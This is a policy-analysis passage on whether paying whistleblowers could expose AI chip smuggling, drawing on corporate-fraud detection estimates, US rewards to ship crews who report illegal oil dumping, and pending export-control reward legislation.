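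All these studies begin with violations that somebody discovered or at least alleged. To estimate how much fraud stays hidden, Dyck, Morse and Zingales used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five big accounting firms that audited most large American companies. After the collapse, outsiders suddenly searched Andersen's former clients much harder than other companies.

Andersen had audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after years of false accounts. Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had lost its clients long before then. Hundreds of companies had to hire a new auditor within months. The new auditors had good reason to check the old accounts carefully, because they would share the blame for any fraud they missed.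 Investors, journalists and regulators were also suspicious of these companies.

The three economists published the estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), which compares Andersen's former clients with companies that had used other big auditors and never Andersen. It counts frauds that began before the collapse and came to light in roughly the two years after it. Many people were looking for fraud at Andersen's former clients in that period, so the comparison shows how much more comes to light under that scrutiny than under the ordinary conditions at the other companies.

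The calculation is short. In each group, the share of companies caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught. Call the share committing fraud *p*, the normal chance of being caught *d*, and the chance for Andersen's clients *a*. Then:

share caught among other companies ÷ share caught among Andersen's clients = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *a*) = *d* ÷ *a*

The unknown amount of fraud cancels out if it was the same in both groups. If the extra scrutiny uncovered every fraud at Andersen's clients, *a* is 1 and the ratio is the normal chance of being caught. Suppose, for example, that investigators exposed 30 frauds among 1,000 Andersen clients and 10 among 1,000 other companies. The normal chance would then be one in three, about what the economists found with the real data.

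Even the new auditors surely missed some frauds, so *a* was below 1. If they found 80%, the normal chance of detection falls from 33% to about 27%. The economists therefore call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound. They conclude that at least two-thirds of frauds go undiscovered and that about 10% of large listed companies are committing fraud in an average year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%).

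The weak point is the assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than anyone else's. If fraud had been one and a half times as common among them, some of the extra discoveries would reflect extra fraud, and the normal chance of being caught could be as high as 50%. Evidence from before Andersen's collapse doesn't suggest that its clients were more dishonest. *Was Arthur Andersen Different?* (Eisenberg and Macey, 2004) compared how often large clients of the big accounting firms had to correct their published accounts, and found that Andersen's did not stand out.

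Enron also made people more suspicious of large companies that had never hired Andersen. If that raised the number of frauds discovered in the comparison group, the chance of detection in a quiet year is lower than one in three. But heavy scrutiny can also turn honest mistakes into accusations, which would inflate the count for Andersen's clients and make normal detection look worse than it is. One-third is a reasonable central estimate, but the true figure could easily be a quarter or a half.

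The estimate that a third of frauds come to light counts discovery by anyone, including auditors, journalists and regulators. If employees expose 17% of that third, they expose about 6% of all frauds. At the health-care share of 41%, they would expose about 14%, assuming that a third of frauds come to light there too. Paying whistleblowers might therefore more than double the share of fraud that insiders reveal and still leave most fraud hidden.

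The companies in the sample were also among the most closely watched in the world. They published quarterly accounts, paid outside auditors to check them, and had thousands of shareholders who could sue. A shell company that buys servers in Malaysia and closes a year later has none of this scrutiny, so the one-third figure may not apply to chips.

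## Ship pollution: rewards for crew who report concealed dumping

Since the 1990s, US courts have paid crew members who report illegal oil dumping by their ships. These cases are the closest available test of whether rewards can expose a hidden physical activity abroad. A merchant ship resembles a hidden data centre much more than a listed company does, because it spends most of its time beyond the reach of American police and only a few workers, usually foreigners, see what happens in its engine room.

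### The pipe and the logbook

Oil and water collect in the bilge, the lowest part of a ship. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, allows a crew to pump this mixture into the sea only if it contains no more than 15 parts per million of oil (*United States of America v. Reederei Karl Schlueter GmbH & Co. KG*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2009). A machine called an oily-water separator removes the oil, and a sensor stops the discharge if too much remains. The crew must record every discharge in an oil record book.

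Disposing of the waste in port costs money, so some engineers fit a "magic pipe" that carries it around the separator and into the sea. They remove the pipe before inspectors arrive and write in the book that the waste went through the separator.

Joseph Poux, a senior environmental prosecutor at the Justice Department, said that an engine-room crew has six to eight people and that nobody else knows how they handle the waste (Whistleblower Network News, *From cruise ships to tankers, big boats dump waste into the ocean*, 2019). Crews usually dump at night, and they often design the bypass so that an ordinary inspection will miss it.

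The 1980 US Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships makes it a felony to knowingly violate MARPOL. *Penalties for violations*, the relevant section of the United States Code, lets a court pay up to half the fine to whoever gave the information that led to the conviction.

### The Caribbean Princess

In late August 2013, engineers on the cruise ship Caribbean Princess pumped about 4,227 gallons of oily waste into the sea 23 miles off England. While doing so, they ran clean seawater through the monitoring equipment to create a false digital record of a lawful discharge. A newly hired British engineer photographed the pipe they had used. He quit when the ship reached Southampton and reported the discharge to the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency.

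Senior engineers took the pipe down and ordered the crew to lie. This partly backfired, because the British agency now had pictures from before and after its removal, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution*. The agency passed the evidence to the US Coast Guard, which examined the ship in New York on 14 September, and some of the crew lied again. In March 2014 investigators boarded in Houston with the company's consent and found black oil inside an older bypass valve that crew members had described.

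Princess agreed in December 2016 to plead guilty to seven felonies. In April 2017 a judge in Miami imposed a $40 million penalty, then the largest ever for deliberate pollution from a ship, and awarded $1 million to the engineer, who had waited more than three and a half years. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the penalty and the award in *Cruise Line Ordered to Pay $40 Million for Illegal Dumping of Oil*.

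The ship had been dumping through bypass equipment since 2005. Many engineers must have served on it in the eight years before a newly arrived engineer exposed the dumping. He first reported it to an agency in Britain, which offered no reward, and he became eligible for one only because the British passed the case on. The programme's most famous success is therefore poor evidence that money persuades people to report, though it gives good reason to think that photographs make a report hard to dismiss.

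### What courts have paid

In the 2009 order, the Pennsylvania court wrote that judges routinely award the full half. The table lists that case and the three precedents the court cited, with the Caribbean Princess case for comparison.

| Ship or company | Year of award | Fine or penalty | People paid | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallenius Ship Management | 2006 | $5 million | 4 | $625,000 |
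| Irika Maritime | 2007 | $500,000 | 1 | $250,000 |
| Overseas Shipholding Group | 2007 | $10.5 million | 12 | $437,500 |
| MSC Uruguay | 2009 | $1.005 million | 4 | $125,625 |
| Caribbean Princess | 2017 | $40 million | 1 | $1 million |

The award is limited to half of the fine for breaking the pollution act, which may be only part of what a company pays. The operators of the tanker PS Dream agreed in 2024 to pay $2 million, but some of that was for other crimes and for environmental projects, so the crew could receive at most $500,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Companies that Own and Operate Oil Tanker Plead Guilty to Environmental Crimes*. Such awards are still large for junior seafarers, and they depend far less on luck than SEC awards do.

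Shipping companies complain that the rewards encourage crews to let pollution continue. Maritime Professional's *Whistleblower Awards* (2012), which takes the industry's side, describes a crew member who collected evidence for eight months while his ship called at 16 ports. He did not tell the four company superintendents who visited or the two teams of outside inspectors. In a Texas case, a court cut a requested award from $500,000 to $200,000 after the company objected that the whistleblower had bypassed its managers. The act gives judges no standard for deciding such disputes.

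The complaint has some merit, since a seafarer who waits for an American port may be paid and one who tells his manager probably won't be. But the first example also reflects badly on the companies. If the crew member's evidence was sound, people whose job included checking the ship visited it six times without finding the dumping. Telling a manager doesn't always resolve the problem either. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a low-ranking crew member on the tanker Swift Winchester told a superintendent at V.Ships, the ship's manager, about a hose that let oily waste escape through the sewage tank, and the case still ended with a $2 million fine.

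### How many prosecutions begin with the crew

The most often quoted figure comes from Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a Washington law firm that reviewed the court records of 100 prosecutions between 1993 and 2017 and credited whistleblowers in 76 of them. Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (2018) adds that courts paid 206 people more than $33 million, an average of about $160,000 each. At least 70% of the cases came from whistleblowers outside the United States.

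The firm makes its money representing whistleblowers, and its partner Stephen Kohn also chairs the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for them. The firm's totals are also inconsistent. In 2018 it put the penalties in its 100 cases at over $270 million, but a year later Kohn's staff gave a total of $177 million for 100 settlements. Both counts said $33 million went to whistleblowers.

Sources with less of a stake also attribute a large share of cases to whistleblowers, though they don't agree on the number. In 2012 the Justice Department put the share at over 50% of prosecutions involving oily-water separators, and in 2019 Poux said that most of his cases now came from whistleblowers. *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases* (Raanan, 2022) reports that the Coast Guard would not give Lloyd's List a number. An estimate of one-half to three-quarters seems safe.

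Some of those reports also depended on inspectors. In 2019, a crew member on the tanker Zao Galaxy revealed the dumping to Coast Guard officers who had come aboard for a routine examination, and he might never have sought them out otherwise.

The share is still far above the 17% of corporate frauds that employees exposed in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales. Part of the difference probably comes from the rewards, but much of it must come from how few other people could expose the dumping. Journalists, auditors and regulators can uncover a company's fraud, but hardly anyone outside the engine room can see a magic pipe. If inspectors caught fewer ships, the crews' share of cases would rise even if crews reported no more than before.

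False reports appear to be rare among the cases prosecutors pursue. Poux said no whistleblower had made up a story in 17 years. He relies on these witnesses, so he is not neutral, but their claims are unusually easy to check. For example, four engine-room crew on the container ship MSC Uruguay sent the Coast Guard a letter and a video. Inspectors found the pipe, compared the ship's tank and alarm logs, and obtained confessions from two engineers. The company accused the crew of sabotaging the ship for revenge and a reward. The government called the accusation unsubstantiated, and the judge awarded the crew the full half.

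George Chalos, a lawyer whose clients include shipping companies, asked Raanan how many reports come from greed or vindictiveness for every accurate one. Nobody has published a count. A crew member motivated by greed is still a good witness if the video is genuine, so it is more useful to measure the accuracy of reports than the motives behind them.

### Prosecuting the false record

The United States generally can't prosecute a foreign ship for dumping outside American waters. MARPOL leaves that to the flag state, the country where the owner registered the ship. Even so, Kohn claimed in slides for the Environmental Law Institute (2019) that the United States enforces MARPOL more than any other country, and he credited whistleblowers.

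American prosecutors get round this by charging crew over the false record instead of the dumping. A foreign ship must have an accurate oil record book while it is in US waters, so a chief engineer who arrives with a book he knows to be false commits an offence in the port, wherever he pumped out the oil. Defendants have argued that this extends American law to the high seas, but federal appeals courts have repeatedly disagreed. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, joined four other circuits in upholding the approach, in an opinion by Judge Mendoza.

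The U.S. Coast Guard therefore tells its investigators to allege a date on which the ship was under US jurisdiction. The false-record offence takes place when the ship arrives, so even old dumping can support a new charge. In Japan, by contrast, the time limit ran from the illegal exports themselves and had begun to expire when Kumagai wrote his letter.

The method still worked in August 2026, when a court in Pennsylvania fined the operator and owner of the MSC Samira III $1.75 million because the crew had shown the Coast Guard a false record book on two visits to Philadelphia, according to The Ritz Herald's *Shipping Firms Fined $1.75 Million for Concealing Oily Waste Discharges*. The announcement mentions no whistleblower. There may not have been one, or prosecutors may have chosen not to mention one.

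### What reporting costs the crew

Foreign witnesses can be stuck in the United States for months, so a crew member who reports dumping may strand his shipmates as well as himself. After the inspection of the Zao Galaxy in February 2019, nine crew members had to hand over their passports and stay near San Francisco. The chief engineer did not appear to be a suspect, but when he asked to go home to the Philippines in July, the government arrested him as a material witness. In September a judge ordered his release by 11 October, eight months after the inspection. Winston & Strawn's *Two Significant Developments in U.S. MARPOL Compliance Enforcement* (2019) notes that many investigations last six months to a year, or longer. Prosecutors have defended keeping seafarers in the country by saying that those who leave are unlikely to return.

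The employer pays the crew's wages, lodging and food during this time, under an agreement it must sign before the Coast Guard releases the ship. Winston & Strawn point out that the daily cost can push a company into a plea deal it would otherwise reject, so some guilty pleas may partly reflect that cost.

Seafarers also risk their careers. The lawyer for the four men from the MSC Uruguay told the court in May 2009 that they could no longer get work at sea. Each award of $125,625, less legal costs, may have had to replace many years of wages. A crew member on the bulk carrier Gannet Bulker faced retaliation for reporting dumping to the Coast Guard through social media, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ship Manager Pleads Guilty and Agrees to $1.75M Fine in MARPOL Case* (2025). The dumping took place in March 2021, but a court did not fine the ship's manager until October 2025.

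### Dumping that nobody reports

The programme does not cover ships that never call at American ports. If the Caribbean Princess had sailed only between European ports, the engineer could not have claimed an American award, and the case would have depended on British prosecutors.

Even ships that visit US ports can avoid detection for a long time. One tanker entered them eight times before the Coast Guard discovered its false records, according to Marine Link's *Maintain Your ORB* (2008). The European Maritime Safety Agency's *Addressing Illegal Discharges in the Marine Environment* found that illegal discharges still occurred regularly in European waters despite more surveillance, and that prosecutions remained few. Nobody knows how many ships dump oil in secret, so the 76% crew share of prosecutions would fit a detection probability of 50% or of 1%.

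### Data centres and warehouses

The false-record offence is the part of the ship-pollution model that carries over best to chips. Buyers of controlled chips have to tell exporters who will use them and where, and BIS now expects exporters to keep records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers. Lying in those documents can be an offence even where the United States has no power over whoever runs the chips, and Singapore's server-fraud case relies on a similar idea. Congress could also copy the reward provision almost word for word.

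Photographs should work at least as well for chips as they do for pollution at sea. A technician can photograph the serial numbers on a rack of servers, and investigators can compare them with the manufacturer's sales records without entering the building. A data centre also stays in one place, but a warehouse is harder to investigate because the servers may leave within days. The Coast Guard received the video from the PS Dream two weeks before the tanker reached New Orleans and knew where to wait for it. A truck leaving a warehouse in Malaysia has no published destination.

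American officials would have much less power over people who hide or smuggle chips than over polluting ships. The Coast Guard can board a ship in an American port without asking another government, and the false record book, the engineers who wrote it and the valuable ship itself are all there. To search a data centre in Malaysia, American officials would need the Malaysian police to cooperate. An award based on a fine is also worthless if the defendant is a shell company with no money. A fund like the SEC's would solve that problem if it could pay even when the government collected nothing from the violator.

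Workers in the chip supply chain may also not recognise the offence. Marine engineers handle the oil record book as part of their job and know that a pipe bypassing the separator is a sign of illegal dumping, while a warehouse worker may not know which servers need an export licence.

The biggest difference between ship pollution and chip cases is where the witnesses live. Seafarers change ships, come ashore in foreign ports and often work for an employer in another country. A contractor at a Malaysian data centre is in a fairly similar position, and risks losing a job and possibly a career. An engineer at a secret site in China could not resign in a foreign port, and would have to report to a foreign government while living under the one that wanted the secret kept.

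## US rewards for reporting export and sanctions violations

BIS, which enforces most US export controls, has no reward programme of its own. People who report smuggled chips can be paid only through programmes that serve other purposes, and these generally pay only if the Treasury or the Justice Department takes action. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let BIS pay for such reports, but it had not become law by early December.

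### What a whistleblower can claim today

The closest fit is a programme at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). It dates from 2020 and rewards reports of money laundering and sanctions breaches. Sanctions ban dealings with particular countries, companies or people. BIS has encouraged people who know of export violations to report them to FinCEN, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the Senate bill.

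FinCEN may be able to pay for tips about some export violations connected with money laundering or sanctions, but only if the Treasury or the Justice Department has acted. A civil penalty from BIS alone does not count. ZTE's sales to Iran would probably have qualified if the programme had existed at the time, because they broke sanctions and the Treasury, the Justice Department and BIS all imposed penalties. Chip smuggling to China is often less likely to qualify. Selling an Nvidia B200 to a private company in Shenzhen without a licence breaks export controls, but it breaks sanctions only if someone in the deal is under sanctions. Otherwise, the tip could qualify only if investigators found money laundering.

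In October 2026, for example, BIS announced a $2 million settlement with Lambda Research, an American software company, for 66 alleged violations that included sales to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). If a case like this ends with the BIS settlement, an employee who reported it gets nothing from FinCEN. Telling BIS also doesn't count as applying for a Treasury award. Friling Law's *OFAC And BIS Violations* (2026) warns that tips to BIS follow a different process, and that reporting brings no automatic reward, anonymity or immunity.

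IAPS compares the FinCEN programme with the proposed one in some detail but cites no award for an export violation.

The Justice Department's pilot programme for corporate crime covers export violations directly. However, the department's criminal division runs it, and exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations. A seller who ignored obvious warning signs might pay a civil penalty to BIS without being prosecuted, and the whistleblower would then receive nothing.

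The Justice Department (2026) announced another programme on 20 October, the first to pay an award up front for tips that lead to criminal charges. According to Crowell & Moring's *New Developments In DOJ Whistleblower Policies And HHS Disclosures* (2026), the programme pays $10,000 to $30,000 once prosecutors file or unseal charges. A whistleblower can still claim a larger award from the corporate pilot later. The early payments are currently available only for tips about health-care fraud and fraud on benefits run by the Agriculture Department, so a chip whistleblower can't receive them.

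The design would suit chip smuggling well. A warehouse worker in Malaysia who is about to lose a job may value $20,000 within a year more than a share of a fine a court might impose in 2031. Awards also don't depend on whether the violator can pay, because the Treasury has committed $25 million to the programme. However, the department has full discretion over each award and pays nothing while the charges remain secret.

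Qui tam suits are rarely an option, because smuggling chips out of the country usually costs the government no money. Their legal future is also uncertain. A federal judge in Florida ruled them unconstitutional in 2024, and the case was on appeal when IAPS researcher Erich Grunewald, in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (2025), suggested extending qui tam suits to export violations. His article makes the fullest case for the Senate bill.

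The State Department's Rewards for Justice programme and a 1955 law on illegal nuclear material and atomic weapons also offer money for information, but neither was designed for commercial chip smuggling.

### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in April 2025. The version that passed on 20 May 2026 would give BIS 120 days to set up a reward programme. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House bill of the same name in December 2025, which differs from the Senate's in several ways that matter to a whistleblower. A House committee has since amended Kean's bill, so some of its terms may have changed.

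| | Senate, as passed | House, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fine that can lead to an award | No minimum | More than $1 million |
| Payment to a whistleblower who qualifies | Commerce Department may pay | Commerce Department must pay |
| Progress reports to the whistleblower | At least every 90 days | Within 60 days, then at least every 180 |
| Employee who tells only the employer | Protection doubtful | Protected against retaliation |
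| Employer who obstructs contact with the department | No rule | Forbidden |
| Money left in the reward fund each year | Returns to the Treasury, except for estimated awards | Fund keeps at least $100 million |

Like the SEC's programme, both versions offer 10% to 30% of the fine the government collects. When setting the percentage, the department would consider how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was.

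The $1 million threshold would exclude most BIS cases. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* counts 53 administrative cases in fiscal 2025, with civil penalties of about $108 million. BIS imposed $95 million of that on Cadence, which makes chip design software. The other 52 cases averaged about $250,000, and at most 13 of them could have exceeded $1 million. The Senate was probably right to drop the threshold, but its version makes every award optional, so the department could refuse to pay a whistleblower who has met all the conditions.

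**Who can claim.** Foreigners can claim rewards, which is essential when so much diversion happens in Asia. The bill excludes federal employees acting in the course of their duties and anyone named on any of three US blacklists. Employees of a blacklisted company can still claim if they aren't listed themselves, so a Huawei engineer could apply.

The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, and the department must not already have it from another source. An employee who confirms an old suspicion might therefore get no reward, even if the confirmation makes a prosecution possible. This would depend largely on whether officials treated new documents about a known suspect as new information.

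Compliance staff, who are among the people most likely to notice a false buyer, would generally face the same 120-day wait after an internal report as at the SEC. The wait doesn't apply if the company is obstructing an investigation, or if reporting is necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm". The second exception suits securities fraud, but smuggled chips mainly harm national security. A compliance officer who sees servers about to leave for China may therefore have to wait the full 120 days, by which time the servers will be running.

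The same exceptions apply to people who obtained their information through a crime. IAPS points out that this may be too generous, because an employee who broke into a colleague's files could apparently become eligible by telling a supervisor and waiting four months.

BIS would run a secure website and also accept anonymous reports, including through a lawyer, but it could require a name before paying an award. The Senate version would also limit awards to people who submitted their information under penalty of perjury, but it includes no procedure for doing so anonymously.

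BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open a formal investigation. The original draft of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), also required BIS to finish most investigations within 180 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The final version requires only that BIS act with "urgency" and within a "reasonable amount of time", and BIS need not confirm that an investigation exists. The press release about the vote, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, from the Office of Senator Mike Rounds, still promised the 30-day updates.

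A deadline will not make officials judge a report well. Japan's trade ministry took about three months to dismiss Kumagai's accurate letter, and a two-month deadline would probably not have changed its decision.

BIS could also ban people who had sent several reports that it found not credible. This is stronger than the SEC's ban, which covers only claims for awards, but also riskier, since an honest employee with little proof may send reports that BIS finds not credible. It would also be hard to enforce against someone who reports anonymously.

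Employees who suffered retaliation could sue for the same remedies as under the Dodd-Frank Act. The Senate version seems to cover people who report to their employer, but it defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. A court might therefore exclude people who complain only internally, as the Supreme Court did under Dodd-Frank. The House version explicitly protects internal reports. It also forbids employers to obstruct contact with the department, a ban that would cover non-disclosure agreements like ZTE's.

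Neither version extends these protections to jobs abroad, so a Malaysian technician could probably collect an award but not sue over being fired.

The department would have to keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, except in public proceedings and criminal investigations. It could also share their details with foreign police if it received the assurances it thought appropriate. Sharing them would help investigators, who need local cooperation to search a warehouse, but it might deter an informant who thinks the smuggler has friends in the police.

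### One award, worked through

BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the illegal transaction. If a company diverts $100 million of servers to China, for example, the maximum fine is $200 million. A data-centre employee who reports the diversion would receive an award that depends on how much of the fine BIS collects.

| Outcome | Collected | Award at 10% | Award at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
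| A large company pays the maximum fine | $200 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| The company settles for $50 million, with $20 million suspended | $30 million | $3 million | $9 million |
| A shell company has $200,000 in the bank | $200,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The employee provides the same information and takes the same risk in all three cases, but in the third, legal costs could easily use up the award.

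Supporters usually quote amounts at the top of the range. IAPS suggests that whoever discovered TSMC's production for Huawei could have earned $300 million. This assumes that TSMC pays a $1 billion fine, which a press report said it might face, and that the whistleblower receives the maximum 30%. Grunewald's more cautious figure of $150 million assumes that an insider reported the production when TSMC had made half the chips.

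The bill might also pay nothing for a tip that leads only to a seizure. It lists forfeiture of property among the results it is meant to reward, but it calculates awards only from fines. If a tip led agents to seize a shipment of servers and nobody was fined, the whistleblower would apparently receive no money. Congress could easily fix this by adding the value of forfeited goods to the calculation.

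### Progress in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Kean's bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same meeting it approved bills to allow ten years for bringing export cases, raise civil penalties and station more BIS officers abroad. Higher penalties would make awards larger, and a longer time limit would help insiders who, like Kumagai, speak up only after leaving the company.

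The Senate passed its version four weeks later without opposition. According to the Congressional Record's *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act* entry, senators took the bill out of the Banking Committee by unanimous consent, which means that nobody objected. The lack of objections is weak evidence of how hard senators would fight for the bill.

The annual defence bill was a chance to enact the whistleblower programme, but the programme does not seem to be in it. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported on 4 December that congressional leaders had approved three other chip measures for the final text: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, mention a fourth proposal, the BLADE Act, among those that lawmakers had circulated. Neither account mentions the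 Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, though the final text had not appeared when Eastland wrote.

A new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill then unless the House passes the Senate's version first or negotiators add it to the defence bill.

The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, which would reveal some of what a whistleblower could report. Insiders would still be useful for reporting tampering with the tracking.

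### Would the programme work?

Grunewald argues that employees of server makers, distributors, resellers and data centres can often see where chips end up, while BIS and the exporters cannot. He notes that BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company knew it was breaking the rules. This is a good reason to pay insiders in particular. A satellite image or customs record may show that servers went missing, but an employee can provide the email in which a sales manager was told where they were going.

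Grunewald thinks the main difficulty is collecting fines from companies with no American presence. Small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia often divert the chips, and BIS may need a foreign government's help to make them pay. Many of them couldn't afford a large fine anyway. But he points out that the big server builders are mostly American, that foreign companies often have business or assets in the United States, and that BIS already collects penalties from both American and foreign companies.

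This supports a programme aimed at employees of large companies, but it does little for resellers' employees. Someone at a Malaysian reseller may know where the servers went without knowing whether the American supplier was complicit. If only the reseller is guilty, there may be no fine large enough to fund a worthwhile reward.

BIS has other ways to punish foreign companies. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms on its Entity List. Under the November rule on remote access, foreigners who help others evade the rule also risk being listed or temporarily banned from receiving exports. These measures can ruin a company that depends on Nvidia chips, but they produce no fine, so a whistleblower whose tip led only to a listing or ban would get nothing under the bill.

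Congress could let BIS pay a fixed amount for such tips, as the Justice Department now does for health-care fraud. But this would weaken the bill's best protection against staged violations, which is that awards depend on the money collected from the violator. Grunewald points out that conspirators who staged a $10 million violation would pay $10 million and get back at most $3 million. With a fixed award, someone could set up a shell company with no assets, smuggle a few servers through it and report it. Fixed awards would therefore have to be modest, and BIS would have to check that the whistleblower had not helped set up the scheme.

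Staffing is a more immediate problem. When Grunewald wrote in June 2025, BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. IAPS replies that whistleblowers would send better leads as well as more of them, and that BIS's funding rose by 23% in fiscal 2026. Both points are reasonable, but BIS would still have to sort the good leads from the bad. If it received 2,000 reports a year, less than a tenth of the SEC's total, and each took one person a day to assess, it would need about nine full-time staff for the assessments alone.

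The reward fund would not pay for those people at first, because under the Senate version it receives only fines from cases that depend on a whistleblower's information or began because of it. Until the first such fine arrived, possibly years later, BIS would have to run the programme from its ordinary budget. Grunewald and IAPS both argue that existing penalties, which IAPS puts at a median of $29 million a year since fiscal 2011, would get the programme going, but most of that revenue would never reach the fund. IAPS adds that the fund might not receive criminal fines at all. In 2025 criminal cases produced about $216 million in fines, forfeitures and restitution, twice as much as BIS's own civil penalties.

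Once the money arrived, it could give BIS a reason to seek fines for their own sake. After paying all outstanding awards, BIS could spend the rest on export enforcement in general. IAPS sees this as a danger and recommends limiting the fund to awards and the costs of running the programme. The Senate version would reduce the incentive by sending most leftover money to the Treasury each year. The House version would let the fund keep at least $100 million, more than half of BIS's budget for fiscal 2025.

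The worry is fair, but BIS already pursues large penalties without a fund. Civil and criminal penalties in its cases rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that the government has meanwhile cut back on training companies to follow the rules.

A fund is more likely to affect which cases BIS chooses. A careless American exporter with the money to pay a penalty would bring in more than a Malaysian shell company that had smuggled ten times as many chips. Whistleblowers' lawyers, who are paid out of the awards, would also prefer cases against companies that can pay.

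## AI chip smuggling, 2023 to 2026: how each known case came to light

The argument for paying people who report smuggled chips depends on insiders knowing things that investigators would otherwise miss. The smuggling cases made public since 2023 should show whether they do, but officials rarely explain how an investigation began. They have done so clearly for only one of the eight cases below, in Singapore, where police acted on an anonymous tip.

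In the table, the delay runs from the first alleged shipment or false statement to the first arrest, charge or trade restriction made public, unless a cell gives another starting point. Most of the entries are allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Goods and value | Route | First known source | Delay | Main legal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore server fraud | Servers that may contain Nvidia chips, about $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia, then unknown | Anonymous tip | 15 months | Charges against five people and six companies |
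| ALX Solutions, California | H100s and other Nvidia chips, tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Not disclosed | 34 months | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor, Florida | 400 older A100s, plus newer chips that agents stopped, about $4 million | Malaysia and Thailand | Not disclosed | 13 months | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper, Texas | H100s and H200s, at least $160 million | US warehouses to China and elsewhere | Not disclosed | 14 months | Guilty pleas by one company and its owner; charges against two more people |
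| Supermicro and OBON | Servers sold for about $2.5 billion, only some of them allegedly diverted | Taiwan and South-East Asia | Not disclosed | About 2 years | Charges against three people, March 2026 |
| Taiwan | 74 servers with B300 chips sent, 56 more seized | Indonesia, Japan or straight to China | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Charges against nine people, August 2026 |
| Greg Lui, California | Servers worth more than $300 million | Malaysia and Singapore | Not disclosed | About 3 years | Arrest, October 2026 |
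| Megaspeed, Singapore | Nvidia hardware worth at least $4.6 billion imported; amount diverted, if any, unknown | Malaysia, allegedly on to China | "Suspicious activity", source not disclosed | About 2 years from the start of the US inquiry | Trade restriction, November 2026; no charges |

Officials knew about the smuggling sooner than the delays suggest. In Operation Gatekeeper, for example, the main defendant had pleaded guilty two months before the Justice Department announced the case.

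### The tip in Singapore

Singapore police raided their suspects on 26 February 2025 and charged three men with fraud the next day. The home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, told reporters the following week that the police had received an anonymous tip, which had not come from any government, and that the United States had made no request (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). A Reuters reporter said the police had raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. Shanmugam confirmed neither number and told another reporter that he did not know exactly how many servers there were.

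The police and the customs service opened their inquiry that same month and raided premises less than four weeks later, according to Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). By comparison, Japan's trade ministry took about three months to dismiss Kumagai's letter. The comparison is a little unfair, because Singapore has not published the date of the tip, which may have arrived well before the inquiry opened.

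The Straits Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case* reports instead that the case surfaced after American officials began looking into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had bought restricted chips through Singapore and other countries. Shanmugam had told reporters that the case was unrelated to the speculation about DeepSeek. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to present the inquiry as Singapore's own work. Both accounts could be partly right, because the worldwide publicity about DeepSeek's models in January 2025 may have prompted someone who already knew about the servers to write to the police.

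Nobody has said who sent the tip. It could have been an employee who had seen the invoices, a bank clerk, or a rival dealer who had lost an order, so this may not be a case of whistleblowing. It is still good evidence for keeping an unpaid, anonymous channel open.

Alan Wei, Aaron Woon and Jenny Lim ran the Aperia Group, a set of Singapore technology companies. According to the charges, they told Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers it was buying. Li Ming, a Chinese national, allegedly told Supermicro in November 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life, a company he controlled, would keep its servers and lease them to others, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026).

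The $390 million figure comes from a bail hearing in March 2025. Devaraj (2025), in *Up to $1 million bail offered to 3 men charged with fraud*, reported that prosecutors believed Wei's and Woon's cases involved about $250 million and Li's about $140 million. Prosecutors were still investigating the scale of the offences at the time.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

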